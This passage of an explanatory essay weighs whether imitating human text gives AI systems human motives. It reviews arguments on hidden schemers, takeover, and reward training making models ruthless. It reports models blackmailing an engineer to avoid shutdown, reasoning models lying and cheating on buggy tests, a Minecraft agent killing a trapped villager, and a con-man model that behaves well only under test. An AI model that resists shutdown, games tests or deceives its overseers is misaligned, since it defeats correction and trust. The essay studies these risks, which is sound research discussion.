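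In the second dialogue, *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, Simplicia explains that the network has learned a method for finding the answer. It arranges the numbers in a circle and uses trigonometry, much as one would count forward on a clock face. She takes this as evidence that training can find the intended rule even when almost every rule that fits the data is wrong. If so, the similar counting argument that almost no possible goals are friendly to people is weaker than it looks.

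Doomimir accepts the result but says it won't work for goodness, because messy tasks don't have a single consistent solution. Simplicia answers that the solutions to some messy tasks are more consistent than one would expect. For example, word2vec and FastText, two programs that represent words as lists of numbers, use different code and text. Their lists look unrelated but become very similar once each word is described by its closeness to a shared set of reference words.

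This is good evidence that human text determines what words mean, but weaker evidence about motives. The 696 missing problems were the same kind as the rest, whereas the mute button was a new kind of situation. In the care home, the wrong rule is also about as simple as the right one.

The two characters discuss a closer parallel, a game-playing program trained on levels where a coin always lay at the right-hand end. When the designers moved the coin, the program kept running to the right. Simplicia points out that moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels fixes this, which would be like adding a few nights with a mute button to the nurses' records. Doomimir asks whether anyone could have predicted that failure, and thinks large models contain thousands like it.

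Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability in Action*, found one in VPT, the Minecraft agent that learned from videos of people and then from reward. The game has human-like characters called villagers, some of whom wear brown. The agent sometimes attacked villagers standing under leaves, but they ran away and it stopped attacking. The researchers then trapped a brown-clothed villager between invisible blocks, with leaves and logs overhead. In about 30% of episodes, the agent punched the villager to death, which takes around 20 punches.

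Jucys and colleagues think the agent mistook the villager for a tree trunk. Their maps of which parts of the image influenced the agent suggest that, from a distance, it relied more on a tree's leaves than on its trunk. Hitting whatever stands under leaves nearly always yields wood.

The researchers call the scene contrived, and they studied only one trained agent. It had spent more than 230,000 hours of game time in reward training, so the case doesn't show whether the confusion came from the videos or from the reward for collecting logs. The confusion could also be a failure of vision rather than motive. An agent that wanted wood for human reasons would also punch villagers if it couldn't tell them from trees, although a person would probably have noticed the difference much sooner.

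The researchers also tried letting the agent attack only when it gave that action a probability of at least 99%. Under this rule, the agent left the villager alone, chopped a real tree and made a wooden pickaxe, but it got stuck trying to dig down through grass and couldn't do its job.

### The actress and her part

Doomimir's best-known argument is an analogy. People capture an intelligent alien and force her to act in a play. She can learn to speak her lines in English and to sing and dance as the choreographer instructs. If the director wonders whether she will rebel after the show, a stagehand's answer that the script makes her character obedient doesn't help. In the second dialogue, Doomimir adds that predicting the conversation in a bar doesn't make someone drunk, and that being drunk would only make the predictions worse. He thinks that predicting nice people likewise doesn't make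 the predictor nice.

Simplicia replies that only behavior matters for safety. The actress doesn't need to be drunk as long as she stays in character, and an AI likewise doesn't need to feel kindly if it reliably works out what a kind person would do and does it. In the terms of the first section, the system could satisfy exclusion and endorsement without intent. This reply is strong if "behavior" covers everything the system will ever do, but people have seen only some of its behavior, and they care about its motives partly as a clue to the rest.

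She also objects that the alien already had goals when her captors found her. The alien works out that she must learn her lines to avoid punishment, whereas a language model has no wishes before training. Doomimir answers that training could still create a goal-seeking part that uses a model of nice people as a tool. If human raters reward answers they like, the system earns more reward by predicting what a nice person would say, but that prediction needn't set the system's goals. People can likewise know what their boss wants without wanting it themselves.

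That answer applies better to reward training than to imitation. A model trained only to predict text is scored on the probability it gives the actual next word, whether that word is kind or cruel, so pleasing people does not raise its score.

### Planning like people without sharing their aims

In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, David Krueger (2019) argues that imitation alone might produce a dangerous goal-seeker. People plan, so a flexible model trained to find a simple account of their decisions should learn to plan too, though probably not exactly as people do. For example, a shopkeeper might plan a year ahead and be content with a comfortable income. The model could learn to plan indefinitely far ahead and always seek more profit, yet make the same choices as the shopkeeper on most days. Planning this way would give it reasons the shopkeeper doesn't have for gathering power.

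Krueger was unsure how much this matters. He noted that small errors in the imitation may be harmless, and that engineers could choose kinds of model that don't easily learn to plan. The chess models in the previous section instead planned less well than the people they copied. They were small by current standards, but they show that imitation doesn't automatically produce a stronger planner than the people being imitated.

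Cohen and Hutter argue that Krueger's unlimited planner would be a poor imitation. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. A system that seized control and then let humanity die out would be easy to tell apart from a person on both counts. Training pushes an imitator to be indistinguishable from a person, so anyone who predicts such an outcome needs to explain carefully how the training goes wrong.

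They add that a predictor has to fit all its data. A model that plans like a person in most contexts but without limits in a few is more complicated than one that plans like a person throughout. Even people's most thorough work is nothing like unlimited planning. An author may spend hours on the wording of a paper, but doesn't first take over the world to make sure the paper gets finished. If a small change to the model would make it predict people better, an advanced training method will probably find it.

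Cohen and Hutter also consider a technical version of the actress, an imitator containing a hidden schemer that behaves well during training and waits for its chance. They argue that during training the schemer would only be useful for approving the output of whatever part of the network predicts people. A component that always answered "yes" would do this equally well, so training should gradually repurpose the schemer's parameters. They don't claim that this settles the matter, because it depends on how the network works. The argument is harder to make when the same parameters are used for both predicting people and scheming.

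These arguments are strongest against outcomes that no human has come close to causing, and less informative about milder failures. A tired nurse might press the mute button too, so a robot that did so could still pass for human. The record also contains no examples of ordinary people using enormous power, because they have never had any. It is hard to check that an imitator is indistinguishable from people when there is no human behavior to compare it with.

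The arguments also don't cover an imitator that engineers later train by reward. Cohen and Hutter contrast imitators with reinforcement learning agents and long-term planners, which developers train to be "as competent as possible, not as human-like as possible". They want regulators to restrict those systems without burdening imitators. Their argument supports the safety of the imitator, β, but not of the reward-trained policy, π. Imitation training would gradually remove a hidden goal-seeker because it contributes nothing to the imitation, but reward training would strengthen it whenever its plans scored well. Cohen's theorem on new situations shows that a KL penalty might do little to prevent that.

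### Reward training after imitation

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, agrees that imitation explains much of language models' good behavior, but expects reward training to undo it. He starts by noting that text prediction, oddly, turns observations of what people write directly into behavior.

Someone who sees Ahmed queuing for ice cream learns something about what Ahmed wants and what happens to people who queue, but seeing this won't make them want to queue unless they already like ice cream or want to fit in. Hunters and soldiers can understand what their targets want without caring about them. A text predictor, by contrast, writes kindly when people do, without needing a wish to fit in. Byrnes thinks this kindness mostly carries over to new situations, because human kindness mostly does.

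He expects later training to change this in stages. Training on human ratings removes much of the model's incoherent and bad-tempered output. Raters can't distinguish lasting kindness from kindness that would end at the first good opportunity, so the ratio between the two stays about the same. Training on results, such as whether a program passes its tests, favors whatever succeeds. Byrnes expects this to increase the share of opportunistic kindness, making models more competent but somewhat less trustworthy. He doesn't know whether developers could avoid that loss of trustworthiness entirely.

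Byrnes estimates that 99% of the explanation for a model's skilled behavior is that people would do the same. He gives the partly invented example of a model producing a difficult proof. Its chance of success is 10^−50 before any training, 0.1% after learning from text, 1% after training on ratings and 30% after training on results. On a logarithmic scale, imitation accounts for 108 of the 114 nats gained, or 95%. But as with the threatening letters, the last few nats can still determine what the model usually does.

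His evidence that training on results erodes good behavior is also thin. He cites heavy users' reports that reasoning models lie and cheat more than their predecessors. But some of the tests used to train those models had bugs that let the models pass by cheating, so the reports don't distinguish the effect of rewarding results from that of accidentally rewarding cheating.

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes argues more generally that an AI can achieve impressive things only by imitating people or by *consequentialism*, which here means wanting some future outcome and searching for actions that bring it about. In his view, thorough search makes mild goals harsh, turning "it is bad to lie" into "it is bad to get caught lying". He reasons that an AI that goes far beyond anything in the human record must have done so through search, and that the kindness it learned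 from text will influence it less and less.

A commenter pointed out that people invented science and writing by pursuing goals, and that most of them aren't ruthless. A good enough imitation might copy this way of pursuing goals, including the social instincts that restrain it. Byrnes replied that a model can imitate a person as he is today, or as he would be after a month of studying mathematics, but not the process of learning. Something else must then determine which of the model's new ideas to keep, and he thinks only success at some goal could do this reliably. They disagree about whether a record of human work contains enough information to teach a model how people learn and restrain themselves while pursuing goals.

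### Asking for behavior far from the record

Even an imitator with no goals of its own can give a dangerous answer if someone asks it to predict the wrong thing. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, considers asking a language model for an article he would publish in 2050, hoping to get research that nobody has done yet. To write anything useful, the model must predict far beyond its training data. If a hostile AI is likely to have taken over by 2050, that AI is the most likely author of an article under his name. A model that predicts very well would then accurately predict what the AI would write to influence its readers. Asking for an article from the near future is safer because less will have changed.

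He argues that imitation can therefore supply only limited help, which he measures in bits. If humanity has a 1 in 32 chance of surviving advanced AI, a request for writing from a future where it survived selects an outcome with five bits of improbability. If the chance is one in a million, the outcome has about 20 bits of improbability, and most futures that fit the request are strange. For example, an asteroid might have struck before anyone built the AI. Very few would be futures in which researchers worked in peace for decades.

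One commenter replied that an improbable request isn't always hard to fulfill. A particular sequence of rainy and sunny days is extremely unlikely, yet a model can easily continue a story set in that weather. The choices between synonyms in the chemical-plant report were improbable in the same harmless way. Wentworth's limit matters most when the request requires new knowledge as well as an unusual setting.

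Despite these limits, he considers imitating researchers the best of the simple proposals. If very capable models arrived next month, he would ask them for research from the near future and read it carefully before asking for research from further ahead.

### How human the motives need to be

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, addressed the other side of the question in a December 2025 talk. He was responding to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that training will give AIs a tangle of alien drives, and that a superintelligent AI with such drives would take over and create a world with almost nothing that people value.

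Carlsmith finds alien drives plausible, though he notes that learning from human text gives AIs human concepts to build their motives from. His main objection is that an AI whose motives aren't fully human will behave strangely in some situations, but not necessarily when much is at stake, and not necessarily by seeking power. Image classifiers, for example, can mistake a gorilla for a school bus after changes to the picture that wouldn't fool a person, yet they work reasonably well on most new pictures.

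Carlsmith thinks the book's argument sets the wrong standard. An AI that ruled the universe would need almost perfect values, but he would worry about a human ruler too. Developers mostly want assistants that follow instructions safely, and an assistant could do this with somewhat inhuman motives. He imagines one that simply refuses certain actions, such as resisting shutdown, as an honest person refuses to lie. Someone with a slightly different idea of honesty might refuse slightly different things and still be safe to work with.

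This works less well for a system that searches hard for ways to reach a distant goal. Carlsmith acknowledges that such a system may look for actions that its refusals don't quite cover. For example, a rule against using the mute button wouldn't stop the care-home robot from disconnecting the bell. The refusals would have to cover enough of the nearby alternatives, and Carlsmith is unsure how hard that would be.

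Human motives could also cause problems. People dislike being shut down or having others alter their minds, and developers want to be able to do both to an AI. An AI with a very human character might resist for the same reasons a person would. Carlsmith gives this as a reason to study how human-like AIs are rather than assume that more resemblance is always safer.

### Whether trained conduct reaches new situations

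Researchers at Anthropic have tested how far good conduct spreads beyond the training examples. In an earlier study, they put models from several companies into fictional dilemmas, and some of the models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports attempts to remove this behavior from older versions of Claude, Anthropic's model. Training a model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas reduced its own misconduct on the test to about zero, even though the model itself faced the dilemma in the test. Training on cases that resembled the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

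Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, a news summary of the research, reports that training on good responses lowered the rate of blackmail from 22% to 15%. When the same responses included ethical reasoning, the rate fell to 3%. Training on 3 million tokens of advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of examples that imitated the test.

If these figures are right, they help explain when matching behavior brings human motives with it. Many goals fit a record of what someone did, but fewer fit a record that also includes the person's reasons. If the nurses had written "she may have fallen" each time they left the desk, a robot whose only goal was quiet would have found their notes harder to predict. But stated reasons are also behavior that can be copied, and the actress could recite them too.

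The results are encouraging evidence that training can teach something broader than a list of forbidden acts. They aren't direct evidence about imitating people, since the training material showed an AI giving good advice rather than ordinary human conduct. A low rate of blackmail could also mean the model recognized a familiar kind of test.

According to ice-ice-bear (2026), a blog that summarized the research, Anthropic traced the blackmail to the original training on text and not to faulty rewards. People blackmail each other, and fiction contains many machines that fight against being switched off. Byrnes credits this training with teaching models kindness, but it may also have taught them to blackmail.

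### What would tell the positions apart

The care home suggests an experiment. Researchers could train an imitator on a record in which two goals always lead to the same act, then test it in situations where they don't. They could repeat the test at several points during reward training and watch how the answers change. The positions lead to roughly these expectations:

| Position | After imitation alone | As reward for results increases |
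|---|---|---|
| Krueger's worry | Some skilled pursuit of a goal people don't have, or planning further ahead than people do | More of the same |
| Cohen and Hutter | Human-like choices and ordinary errors | No reassurance |
| Byrnes | Mostly human-like choices | More ruthless choices |
| Carlsmith | Some strange choices, few of them dangerous | Depends on how hard the system searches for ways around its refusals |

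The kind of error matters more than the number. VPT didn't chase villagers that ran away, which suggests confusion rather than a lasting goal of harming them. An agent that followed or trapped them would be much stronger evidence of a goal that people don't share. The clearest sign that Krueger's worry is justified would be an imitator that, before receiving any reward, planned further ahead than any of its demonstrators.

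Testing Byrnes's prediction requires comparing models that start from the same imitation policy and receive different amounts of reward for results. The tests that determine the reward should be free of loopholes, or the experiment would have the same flaw as the reports he cites. Researchers could also take a model that has learned to give ethical advice, train it further on results alone, and see whether it still behaves well. If it did, even after this training had greatly improved its abilities, Byrnes would have less reason to expect ruthlessness by default.

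Doomimir's position is the hardest to test. When Simplicia asks him for a prediction, he compares the AI to a con man who borrows $5 and pays it back so that his victim will lend him more. Such a system would pass every test in which misbehaving gained it little. Carlsmith likewise says developers must rule out scheming in some other way before they can trust experiments on how an AI generalizes. Testing models too weak to plan such a deception avoids the problem, but doesn't show what stronger ones would do. Researchers could look inside the network trained on modular addition and see the method it used. If they could read a large model's aims as clearly, they would no longer have to infer them from its behavior.
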